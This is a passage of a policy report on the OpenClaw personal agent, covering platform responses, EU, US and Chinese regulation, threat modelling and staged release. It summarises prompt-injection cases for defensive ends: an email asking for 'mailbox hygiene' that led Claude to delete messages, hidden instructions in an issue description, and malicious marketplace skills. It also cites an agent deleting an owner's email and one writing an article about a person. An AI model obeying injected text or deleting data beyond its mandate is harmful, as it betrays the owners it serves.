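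A broad cut-off could therefore make honest owners less safe. Local models lack the safety filters of hosted ones, and smaller models are easier to fool with a prompt injection. If an owner switches from Claude to a small local model to save money, the agent still reads the same newsletters in the same mailbox, but with less protection. Suspending a known attacker's account makes more sense, because the attacker at least has to find a worse model or open a new account.

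It is hard to tell how much OpenClaw depended on cheap access to Claude. Weekly downloads reached their record after Anthropic had let subscribers back in, so the recovery doesn't prove that the project could do without that access. All the large providers together would have much more power than one alone, but OpenAI employs OpenClaw's creator and several Chinese companies sell services based on the program.

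### Code hosts

GitHub can see who contributes to a project, how quickly it is growing and which flaws people report through the site. It can suspend accounts or take a repository down. It left OpenClaw's repository up all year and publicised the project with an admiring article about its maintainers.

Removing OpenClaw from GitHub would have accomplished little after the viral week. Its licence lets anyone republish the code, and by 2 March GitHub users had made 47,700 forks (copies of the repository under their own accounts). Installed copies would also have kept running, and their owners might have lost their usual source of security fixes. GitHub's best opportunity was probably in the first days of rapid growth, when it could have shown a warning on the project's page or offered the maintainers help with reports. GitHub would need a rule for choosing which projects get a warning, because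 most fast-growing software doesn't run commands generated by a language model on people's computers.

### Cloud hosts

A cloud company can see which of its servers accept connections from the internet, and can block a port or shut a server down. It also chooses the settings in any one-click installation it offers. This gives it more influence over beginners than the project's documentation has, because people pay for a one-click installation to avoid choosing the settings themselves.

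The few services described publicly made very different choices. Kilo and Cloudflare restrict the agent from the start. OpenClaw's own container images, which are convenient for hosting, accept connections from other machines by default, although the gateway now requires a login. Nobody seems to have compared the one-click services systematically, so it is unclear which approach is typical.

Three Chinese cloud companies could have made a large difference, because they hosted about half of the copies exposed on 31 March. If they had closed OpenClaw's usual port unless the customer asked for it to be open, they could have reduced the number of exposed copies by up to about 31,500. Customers who wanted remote access could still have used a private network. Others might have reopened the port or moved to a cheaper host, but the port would have stayed closed on forgotten test servers.

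Hosting companies also attract people the project's maintainers have tried to discourage. An OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow warned on Discord that the program was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. A host that lets people run it without one takes on those customers, and arguably some of the responsibility for protecting them.

### Chat apps

The company behind a chat app can identify automated accounts by their registration or behaviour and suspend them. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users, so the company can't read them, but Discord can read what people post in its channels. None of the big apps appears to have blocked OpenClaw in 2026. A ban by one of them would have inconvenienced OpenClaw's users, but they could still have reached it through the many other apps its gateway connects to, or through the gateway's own control panel in the browser.

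Chat apps can do more good by showing agents a stable, verified ID for every sender. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, a false display name was enough to fool an agent. Verified IDs help agents' owners without requiring the app to decide which agents to allow.

### Employers

An employer usually controls both the work computer and the work accounts. It can block the installation on managed laptops, look for the gateway among their running programs, or scan the office network for the gateway's port. Network traffic is less useful evidence because a connection to Anthropic could come from an approved tool, and an agent with a local model may not contact a provider.

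A company can't see what an employee runs on a home computer, but if the agent logs in to the work mailbox, the login appears in the account records. Requiring approval before any outside program can connect to company mail therefore catches cases that a ban on installing the agent would miss. Employees could still get around this requirement by forwarding work mail to a private address, though most would know they were breaking a rule.

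Bills are another clue. ServiceNow and Uber were among the companies that had used up their annual token budgets by May, according to Axios, citing The Information. That spending was on AI agents in general, presumably approved ones. An employee's private flat-rate subscription doesn't appear in the company's accounts, so Anthropic and Google may have unintentionally helped employers slightly by placing limits on those subscriptions.

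The clearest bans came from Chinese state bodies and state-run companies in March. A ban is easy for a private company to announce, but it gives employees who find the agent useful a reason to hide that they use it. Offering an approved version with restricted access should reduce that temptation. After the Antigravity suspensions, when users complained that they had lost their Google accounts, VentureBeat advised companies to keep AI development separate from the accounts their staff use for everything else.

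### What the creators got

On 14 February, 82 days after he published the code, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take over the project. He had turned down an offer from Meta. Sam Altman said Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents". The report of the first broad audit came 219 days after the announcement.

Meta bought Moltbook, then 41 days old, on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Less than six weeks earlier, Meta's technology chief had said he didn't find the site particularly interesting, and Wiz had shown that any visitor could rewrite its posts.

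Other developers could easily conclude that they are better off publishing first. Both creators were rewarded for attracting an audience, and neither had to show that an outsider had reviewed the product. A developer who waits three months for testers also risks someone else releasing the same idea. Skipping review mostly harmed other people, such as the owners whose keys were exposed.

Two cases can't show that such rewards cause early releases, though. Steinberger had already built and left a successful software company, and he wrote OpenClaw for his own use, so he hardly needed the project to find a job. Most people who publish an agent get neither a job nor a buyer, and they don't make the news. No one outside Meta knows whether Moltbook's security record lowered its price. The effect on later developers is more worrying, but there is no good evidence on that yet. Buyers could weaken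 the incentive by making part of the payment depend on an outside review, which would cost them very little compared with what they spend on AI.

### What large firms bring

Large companies also built on OpenClaw after criticising it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened it to a virus in February, and by May Microsoft was testing an OpenClaw-based desktop called ClawPilot among its staff. These positions can be consistent, since a company may dislike a program's security and believe it can build a safer version. Testing it internally first is also more careful than what Steinberger did.

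NVIDIA publishes a guide to installing OpenClaw. Among other uses, the guide suggests letting the agent install software through the terminal. It also warns readers that they can't eliminate all the risk and that they proceed at their own risk. NVIDIA sells chips that local models run on, so it gains whenever an owner follows the guide, regardless of what happens to the owner's files.

In these companies' favour, they have the security staff and money that a lone developer lacks. Steinberger was running the project at a loss before OpenAI hired him. OpenAI's programme later brought in Trail of Bits to audit the code, and NVIDIA and Tencent supplied scanners for skills on ClawHub. The project needed this help because it had hundreds of thousands of users and no budget for bug reports.

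The companies' own products are less reassuring. The Next Web reports that Tencent built a platform for businesses directly on OpenClaw. Tencent's QClaw did much worse than OpenClaw in the attack tests by Wang, Gao and colleagues. The two ran on different models, so the gap isn't purely Tencent's doing, but an agent from a large company is evidently not always safer. All the help with audits and scanners arrived after OpenClaw had become famous, so it could repair flaws but came too late to protect the first users.

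### The foundation since February

The OpenClaw Foundation published version 2.0 on 30 August. The release is easier to install, but it leaves passwords and API keys unencrypted on disk. The project has also started its extended-stable releases and fixed the flaws the auditors found. It is more organised than it was in January, when Steinberger was still looking for people to check the code.

The foundation's independence is open to dispute. VentureBeat described the project as independent but also as financially backed and strategically guided by OpenAI. The documentation favours OpenAI's models only slightly. It covers Anthropic's in great detail, and anyone who sets up OpenClaw with an Anthropic account gets Claude Opus 5.5 by default. OpenAI's subscriptions are simpler to connect, but that is because OpenAI permits it.

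The foundation can stay neutral between models more easily than it can accept slower growth. OpenAI would benefit from wider use of personal agents whichever model they called, so its support gives the foundation a reason to favour growth, and stricter defaults might slow it. Unlike the companies around it, the foundation can change the default settings for everyone who installs the official version, but it still left the sandbox off in version 2.0.

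## What the law requires of an experimental release

No European or American law required Steinberger to have his agent tested before he published it in November 2025. A private person who gives away a similar agent today still needs no permission in Europe or the United States. A company that sells the agent or runs it for customers faces more rules, but most leave the company to check its own product, and some apply only after something goes wrong.

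### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as Claude, separately from the AI systems that people build with them. The duties for models fall on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenClaw contains no model, so its developers don't have these duties. They could argue that OpenClaw alone isn't an AI system either, but a regulator would probably assess it as it works once an owner connects a model.

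Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, though Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, practices that Article 5 prohibits, or systems subject to Article 50's transparency rules.

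Article 50 matters most for a personal agent. Anyone who supplies a system that deals directly with people must make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Suppliers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives a marking deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August, while newer ones have had to comply from the start. An OpenClaw agent that emails a restaurant or answers in a group chat deals with people who never installed it, so its open-source licence may not exempt it from these duties.

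It is less clear whether Article 50 applies to a hobbyist. According to inno3's *Open Source and AI*, a system counts as "made available on the market" only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. But the act also covers "putting into service", which means supplying a system directly to its user for first use, and that definition doesn't mention commerce. Even if Article 50 applies, it requires a label, not a security test. Scott Shambaugh already knew that an AI had written the article about him, so a label would not have told him anything new.

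The high-risk rules are stricter. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields they cover. They apply to ranking job applicants but not to tidying an inbox. If a company used a general-purpose agent to rank applicants, Article 25 would make the company, not the hobbyist who wrote the harness, responsible as the provider of a high-risk system.

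In July, the EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay makes little difference to personal agents, which mostly fall outside the high-risk fields. Even in those fields, most providers may assess their own systems. Article 2(10), reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, also exempts owners who use an agent privately from the duties of users.

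### Who counts as a manufacturer

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) fits OpenClaw's problems much better, because it deals with insecure default settings, known flaws and missing updates. It covers software supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the act on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the guidance, and the table applies that summary and the act itself to agents.

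| Who supplies the agent | Status under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| A private person publishes it free of charge | outside the act |
| A volunteer contributes code but doesn't control releases | outside the act |
| A foundation maintains a free agent that companies build into products | open-source steward, with lighter duties |
| A company sells a version that customers install | manufacturer, with full duties |
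| A company gives it away to earn money from another service | probably a manufacturer |
| A company runs it on its own servers and customers only log in | usually outside the act |

A developer can accept some money without becoming a manufacturer, but the limit is uncertain. In the act's introduction, lawmakers give two signs of commercial activity: donations that exceed the project's costs, and support sold for more than it costs to provide. According to Orrick, the Commission is more lenient and doesn't infer an intention to profit from a donation link, even if donations exceed costs, or from the mere option to buy support separately. A developer who relies on the Commission's view takes some risk, since a court could disagree. Steinberger wouldn't have had this problem in January, when he was paying for the project himself.

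The OpenClaw Foundation is probably a steward, which the act defines as an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Companies such as Tencent build products on OpenClaw and help the project. A steward must write a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report attacks that exploit flaws in software it helps to develop. It cannot be fined for any breach of the act. The article that creates these duties doesn't apply until 11 December 2027, so on a literal reading the foundation doesn't yet have to report anything.

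GitHub isn't covered either, because hosting code in an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying a product. The same is probably true of ClawHub while its skills are free.

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because hosted agents attract the least technical owners. A customer who uses WhatsApp to reach an agent on someone else's server hasn't installed a product. But if the host supplies a phone app that doesn't work without the server, the act covers both the app and the server. Another EU law, the NIS 2 directive on network security, covers cloud services, but generally only those run by medium-sized or larger companies. A small start-up that hosts agents and promises to have one running in 60 seconds could therefore fall outside both laws, while a company selling the same agent as a download would have to meet the act's full requirements.

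### What a seller must do before launch

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must assess a product's cybersecurity risks and document how it deals with them before putting the product on the market. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities and be secure by default. Security updates should install automatically where appropriate, with an easy way to opt out. The manufacturer must also protect stored data, for instance by encrypting it, and must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years.

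OpenClaw 2.0 would have trouble meeting these requirements if a company sold it unchanged. It leaves the sandbox off and keeps passwords and API keys unencrypted on disk. Each of its extended-stable lines receives fixes for only a month. This is less of a problem because a manufacturer is allowed to fix only the newest version if customers can move to it at no cost.

A company that builds a product on OpenClaw with few changes can't shift responsibility for that product to the foundation. It has to check the open-source parts it uses, for example by looking up known vulnerabilities and running its own tests. If it finds a flaw, it must fix the flaw in its own product, tell the maintainers and, where applicable, share the fix. Owners who installed OpenClaw for free could also benefit from those fixes.

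For ordinary products, though, the manufacturer may do the whole assessment itself. The act sets stricter procedures for categories it lists as "important", including general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes. An agent sold mainly to run someone's lights and locks could belong there. Its maker could still assess it alone by following an official European standard, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that no such standard had official status in July. Without one, an outside body has to examine the product. This is the only way EU law might force an independent review of a personal agent before it goes on sale, and it depends on how the company describes the product, because authorities look at a product's main function, which Orrick explains they judge partly by its advertising.

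A company may release unfinished software, such as a beta, that doesn't meet these duties, but only for as long as testing requires and with a visible notice that it doesn't comply. The act's introduction adds that the company should assess the risks before release. OpenClaw's description of itself as "both a product and an experiment" wouldn't exempt a company from these duties if it kept selling the software for a year.

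### Reporting attacks

Manufacturers already have to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting, a duty that began on 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also tell affected users. The duty also covers products that were on the market before the act, so a company that started selling an agent in February has to report too.

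The duty to report a flaw begins when the company becomes aware that someone is exploiting it, and the deadline runs from that moment. If a company had been selling OpenClaw when DepthFirst found CVE-2026-25253, it would not have had to report the flaw until it had reliable evidence of an attack. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU's new reporting platform doesn't yet record when a company became aware that a vulnerability was being exploited, so companies need their own records to show that they reported on time.

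Fines for manufacturers can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The act's fines apply only from December 2027, so the reporting duty has no EU-wide penalties for its first 15 months.

### Who pays for the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to the introduction to the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by an unsafe product even if it wasn't at fault, and failing to provide security updates can make a product unsafe. Software counts as a product under the directive whether customers install it or use it on a server. A hosting company that falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore still have to compensate its customers.

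The directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a person harmed by a hobbyist's free open-source agent can't sue the hobbyist under the directive. If a company has built the hobbyist's code into its own product, the company is liable for defects in that code.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the owner didn't use professionally. If a company had sold Summer Yue her agent in Europe, the loss of private emails could have counted, but only if they were expensive or impossible to recover. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves, so an owner whose agent leaked their invoices might have no claim under the directive.

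An injured person can still sue for negligence under national law in such cases, and that law can apply to free software. They have to prove carelessness, which is hard if the developers documented the risk. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but a disclaimer accepted by the owner doesn't bind an outsider such as Shambaugh. In his case, the operator of MJ Rathbun would be a more obvious defendant than the developers of OpenClaw.

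### Personal data and the Moltbook breach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A developer who only publishes code doesn't handle users' data and normally has no duties under the GDPR, but someone who runs a website where owners register does have them, even if the site is free and has no company behind it.

A site under the GDPR must, from its first day, protect data like the email addresses and private messages that Moltbook left exposed. It must also assess the risks before any processing that is likely to endanger people's rights. After a breach, it has 72 hours to notify a data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to harm anyone, and it must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Wiz reported Moltbook's fault late on 31 January, so the deadline would have been late on 3 February.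 Failing to secure data or give the required notice can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

These rules would bind Moltbook's American operator only if he was offering the service to people in the EU. Being able to open the site from Europe doesn't necessarily meet that test. Where the GDPR does apply, authorities can act faster than they can under product law. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*, they can suspend data processing, search premises without notice and impose fines.

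Private owners who use an agent for household purposes are mostly exempt, but an employer that lets one read customers' mail is not. The employer has to know what the agent does with the data and which model provider receives it.

### The United States

The newest American AI laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, put safety duties on large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Someone who writes a harness and rents a model doesn't become a model developer, however many people run the program. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore have to publish safety plans for the models inside an agent, while the agent's author has no comparable duty.

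The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, has begun work on standards for AI agents. These could eventually give reviewers an agreed way to test an agent's identity checks, permissions and resistance to prompt injection. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but they may still matter in court, because a judge deciding whether a developer was careless can compare its work with a recognised standard.

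Consumer protection law is the most likely to apply to a small company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, such as advertising an agent as secure when nobody has tested it. It can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A company that sold beginners an agent with an open control panel could fall under either rule. OpenClaw's documentation had many honest warnings, which make deception harder to prove.

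The FTC usually acts after consumers are harmed, and its authority generally doesn't extend to genuine non-profit organisations. That may protect the OpenClaw Foundation, but not the companies that sell services based on its code. State laws also require notifying people of data breaches, but they define personal data differently, so a leak of email addresses and agents' API keys would not necessarily require notice in every state.

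### China's limits on state bodies and banks

China acted earlier than the others, but mainly on its own institutions. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported on 11 March that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to tell their superiors about copies already installed so that these could be checked and possibly removed.

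*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (The Star, 2026) reports that some notices went further, barring employees of state banks and some agencies from installing OpenClaw even on their own phones if these used the company's network. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it (Parashuraman, 2026). Recipients may not have all received the same instructions, so "ban" is accurate for some of them and too strong for others.

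Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database also published security guidelines, and that the central bank separately warned about AI in finance. None of these measures stopped private individuals or companies from installing the program, and local governments were offering subsidies for businesses based on it in the same month.

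The notices didn't put any duties on the people who publish agents. However, China's 2023 measures cover companies that offer generative AI services to the public. If a service can influence public opinion, the company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. These requirements can apply before or around launch, even if the service is free. They mainly cover the content a service generates, so a program could pass the assessment and still give its owner's passwords to a stranger.

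### Warnings and voluntary guidance

The Dutch data protection authority warned people and organisations about OpenClaw and similar experimental agents on 12 February 2026, 80 days after Steinberger published the code and about two weeks after the viral week. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers* reports that the authority was worried about data breaches, account takeovers and outsiders gaining remote access. The authority advised against using such agents on systems holding sensitive or confidential data. Belgium's cybersecurity centre also warned about OpenClaw.

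Both warnings came much sooner than any new law could have, and officials could issue them without deciding who was legally responsible for the program. But the warnings could work only if owners heard about them. They probably did the most good inside companies, where a security officer could use them to justify restrictions. Someone who had just bought a Mac mini to run an agent was less likely to read notices from a Dutch regulator.

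Singapore's government published a governance framework for agentic AI in January, before most people had heard of OpenClaw. It recommends limiting an agent's access and tools in advance, making particular people accountable for it, adding technical controls and teaching users about their responsibilities. These measures cover much of what went wrong in the following weeks. But the framework is voluntary, and it is meant for organisations that deploy agents, which have managers and procedures that a single developer publishing free code lacks.

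### The open-source developers' objection

After the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, several open-source organisations warned of a "chilling effect on open source software development", according to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Volunteers who give code away have no income from it to pay for documentation and assessments, and they can't control how others use it. If they had a manufacturer's duties, many would probably stop publishing code or stop maintaining what they had already published. Everyone would then lose useful software, and existing users would stop getting security fixes.

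Lawmakers accepted much of this. The final act leaves out private individuals who publish free software, protects contributors and exempts stewards from fines. It puts the main burden on companies that earn money from the code, which can afford the checks and include the cost in their prices.

The exemption makes sense for a software library, because ordinary people normally get such a library as part of a product that a company has checked. OpenClaw reached hundreds of thousands of people directly, so many of them were running code that no company had checked. The exemption gives much the same protection to a volunteer who releases an agent with access to users' email as to one whose charting library is used by a bank, although the agent can do far more harm to people who can't judge the risk.

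The law could still impose a few duties on a free program, depending on what it can do and how many people use it. Publishing an agent with the sandbox turned on costs a developer much less than a five-year support programme, and OpenClaw already had a sandbox. Developers could fairly answer that nobody has a reliable count of an open-source program's users, and that a threshold could apply to a volunteer overnight, as it would have to Steinberger in January. Given these problems, a duty to choose safer defaults would be easier to justify than a duty to pay for an audit.

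The act lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes in which outsiders check open-source software against some or all of the security requirements. Users, companies and public authorities could pay for these checks, so the developer wouldn't have to.

### When each rule applies

| Rule | Private person giving an agent away | Company selling or hosting it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
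| AI Act, transparency | unclear | yes | at release |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | rarely | only for listed uses, from December 2027 | before release |
| Cyber Resilience Act, security requirements | no | if customers install it, from December 2027 | before sale |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | no | if customers install it, since September 2026 | after an attack |
| Product Liability Directive | no | yes, from December 2026 | after damage |
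| GDPR | only if they handle other people's data | yes, if it serves people in the EU | before processing and after a breach |
| US consumer protection law | possibly, for false claims | yes | usually after harm |
| China's March 2026 notices | no | no, they restrict state bodies and banks as users | when an employee installs it |

Most pre-release rules apply only to products supplied commercially, and OpenClaw had its users before anyone was selling it on a large scale. The GDPR is the main exception because it can apply to a free service as soon as the first user registers. Under the GDPR, Moltbook's operator would have had a legal reason to check the database before launch if he was offering the site to Europeans, but Steinberger had no comparable reason to check the gateway.

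## How a release can be reviewed and staged

Steinberger could have had the gateway checked at little cost before he published it, though no law required him to. A developer can write down what might go wrong, ask an outsider to attack the system, start with a limited group of users, set conditions for admitting more, and plan how to withdraw the release.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, where they could get in and what the developer will do about it. OpenClaw's developers wrote one using ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An early copy, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), is dated 4 February, 72 days after Steinberger published the code and just after the viral week.

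The later version, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, marks five boundaries between less trusted material and more trusted parts of the system. Material crosses them when a message reaches the gateway, conversations share an agent, a tool runs, the agent reads outside content, or an owner installs a skill. The developers rate each threat by likelihood and impact, then link them into chains. In one chain, an attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past the marketplace's checks and collects passwords, which is roughly what the ClawHavoc attackers did on 31 January.

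A threat model helps only if someone acts on it. OpenClaw's developers still list the two most urgent recommendations in its threat model as work to do: running skills in a sandbox and checking sensitive actions before they take effect. The document also labels the Docker sandbox as the default, although the project's other documentation says it is off unless the owner turns it on. This is a serious mistake because beginners mostly run the defaults.

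Outsiders wrote their own threat models soon after the viral week. MITRE published a rapid investigation on 9 February, and by 20 February Huang (2026) had worked through the public code layer by layer in *OpenClaw Threat Model*. Neither needed Steinberger's help, so the lack of a threat model in November reflected priorities more than difficulty. A one-page threat model would have been enough to raise the question of what happens when an owner clicks a hostile link.

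### Asking an outsider to break it

The tests by Eykholt and colleagues at IBM show what an outside test involves. For one of the two company-built agents, a programming assistant, the testers received the code, a diagram of the infrastructure and a separate copy of the system that they could attack without disrupting customers. They described two possible attackers, one who could only read a project and comment on it and one who could also change its code, and listed each attacker's possible goals. They then tried to achieve those goals, and managed to run their own commands on the machine that hosted the agent. Having the code saved them time, but they didn't think an attacker would need it.

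Afterwards, the testers asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The assistant's team had assumed that anyone who assigned a problem to the agent consented to everything it then did. But the testers could hide instructions in the problem's description, where the agent would read them and the person couldn't see them on the screen. The developers had also trusted their existing monitoring, which didn't flag the agent's actions because they came from inside the company's network. People rarely question assumptions like these about a system they built, which is a good reason to have someone else review it.

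An outside test can be quick. Wiz found Moltbook's open database within minutes of browsing the site. After the third fix, Wiz found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up for a planned product for developers. A developer therefore needs to leave time for a second test after the repairs.

Steinberger held a test of sorts in early January, when strangers on Discord spent a night trying to manipulate his agent. In a February interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he recalled that the agent laughed at people who tried prompt injection. This was a fair test of one well-configured agent's resistance to hostile messages, but it did not cover the control panel, where DepthFirst found a serious flaw a few weeks later.

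Many small developers won't know whom to ask or what to look for, and someone who vibe-codes a site over a weekend is far more likely to accept a safe default than to write a threat model. Eykholt and colleagues therefore want researchers to provide hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call. Wiz similarly suggests that AI coding tools could turn on database access rules by default.

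### Who goes first, and when to let in more

Releasing an agent to a small group first limits how many people a failure can hurt, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose a developer gives an agent to 1,000 volunteers for a month and none of them loses any mail. If each user's monthly risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no losses is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls below 5% once *p* is above about 0.3%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the risk is no higher than 3 in 1,000. With 300,000 users, the University of Hong Kong's lower estimate for OpenClaw in early February, that risk would mean 900 people losing mail each month.

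A trouble-free month with 10,000 users would lower the limit tenfold, which is the argument for widening access in steps. The calculation assumes that users notice and report losses, and that the first group resembles the later ones. Early volunteers are usually more skilled than later users, and they may give the agent easier work. Summer Yue's agent worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but she learned very little from this about how it would handle her real one.

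Developers should choose the conditions for widening access before the first group starts, because they will find it hard to think of reasons to wait once the project is gaining thousands of users a day. For a mail agent, they might require that every way an outside tester found to take control of it has been fixed, that it leaves a very large dummy mailbox alone when told to wait, and that its owner can stop it from a phone.

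A plan for withdrawal depends on who runs the software. The operator of a hosted service can close registration, cancel login tokens and switch the agents off. The author of an open-source program can do much less. Fortune reports that Steinberger told Fridman he came close to deleting OpenClaw, exhausted from acting as his own legal and security team. Deleting it would have left the installed copies running without fixes, as would a removal by GitHub. A better plan for such a project would name someone who can publish security updates if the author quits, and explain how to warn existing owners.

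### From GPT-2 to the research preview

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI therefore released it in four sizes, from smallest to largest. The version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

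OpenAI used the time for research. Four universities and institutes studied how easily generated text fools people, how extremists might use the model, how biased it was and how well software could detect its output. The company also watched online forums where misuse seemed likely. It found some talk of misuse there, which had declined by mid-May, but no clear case of anyone acting on it.

Those findings don't show that staging worked, because GPT-2 might have caused just as little trouble if OpenAI had released it all at once. A student in Munich also replicated the model but decided not to publish it, and a group at Brown University published a similar one, partly to show that it was possible. They had to train a large model to copy GPT-2, whereas Steinberger built the first version of OpenClaw in an hour, so the author of a harness gains much less time by holding the code back.

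*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places AI releases on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases are easier for outsiders to examine but give the developer less control over how the system is used. OpenClaw was at the open end of the scale from its first day, while Moltbook was a hosted service.

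Solaiman designed the scale for models. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people can't run one even if they can download it. But a harness like OpenClaw runs on an ordinary laptop and calls a model on someone else's computers, so publishing its code gives nearly everyone a usable system at once.

A staged release also works only if nobody leaks the model. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the model itself later, but the model leaked after 12 days. Solaiman writes that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

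Another weakness of staged release is that the company normally chooses who gets early access, and testers may hold back criticism if they fear losing it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore recommends audits during a staged release and suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users.

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic launched an invitation-only preview of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in a person's browser (Willison, 2025, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*). Anthropic started with 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan, opened a waiting list and promised to widen access as its safeguards improved.

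Before previewing its Claude extension for Chrome, Anthropic tested it on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*. When the agent acted without approval, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email calling for "mailbox hygiene" got Claude to delete a user's messages. New protections cut the success rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of attacks specific to browsers, they cut it from 35.7% to zero.

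Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate", and for a mass release he was surely right. If every user faced one such attack, it would succeed against about 112 people in a group of 1,000 and 33,600 in a group of 300,000. The real numbers would depend on how often people face attacks. Anthropic also recommended against running the extension without approval, and by default users had to grant it access to each website. Later, Anthropic cited Claude's improved resistance to prompt injection among its reasons for opening the extension to all Max subscribers. Staging is supposed to work this way, but a promise to expand as "confidence" grows lets the company decide what is good enough.

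Anthropic's next preview widened much faster. Cowork, an agent that reads, changes and creates files on a user's computer, was at first available only to Max subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (Willison, 2026) dates the launch to 12 January and notes that $20 subscribers had access by 16 January. Four days is very little time to learn from a first group, and a high price limits that group to people who can pay, whether or not they understand the risk. *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that the preview had a flaw already known from Claude Code, and that Anthropic left much of the responsibility for safe use to users. The label "research preview" therefore does not by itself guarantee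 that a release is safe or carefully staged.

OpenAI briefly limited who could use GPT-6 Astra and, for longer, what most users could do with it. On 3 September 2026, it began offering the model to a limited set of organisations and announced that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. It restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

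### An agent that went viral by invitation

Manus, a general-purpose agent from a small Chinese start-up, became famous in March 2025 even though hardly anyone could use it. OODAloop reports that fewer than 1% of the people on its waiting list had received an invitation, while its Discord channel had more than 186,000 members. Sellers on a second-hand marketplace asked between 999 and 50,000 yuan ($137 to $6,900) for an invitation code, according to Global Times. The Standard's *Chinese AI agent Manus opens registration for free* gives a later peak of 100,000 yuan. These seem to be asking prices, not necessarily what buyers paid.

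The invitations kept the number of users small and let the company decide how quickly to add more. Manus relied on other companies' models, as OpenClaw does, so a small team without its own model can limit access if it runs the service itself.

But limiting invitations didn't keep Manus out of the news, and the scarcity may well have added to the excitement. Because invitations were resold, some places could go to whoever paid most, which is a bad way to choose testers. *How to Join the Manus AI Beta Program*, an online guide, directed people who couldn't get in to OpenManus, an open-source agent with similar abilities that required no invitation.

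The invite-only limit on Manus wasn't a safety measure. A partner at the company attributed it to a shortage of servers. Manus opened to everyone in May 2025, about two months after its launch, according to KrASIA's *AI agent platform Manus drops invite-only barrier*. Two months is long enough for a useful outside test if somebody plans one.

### What open code leaves to stage

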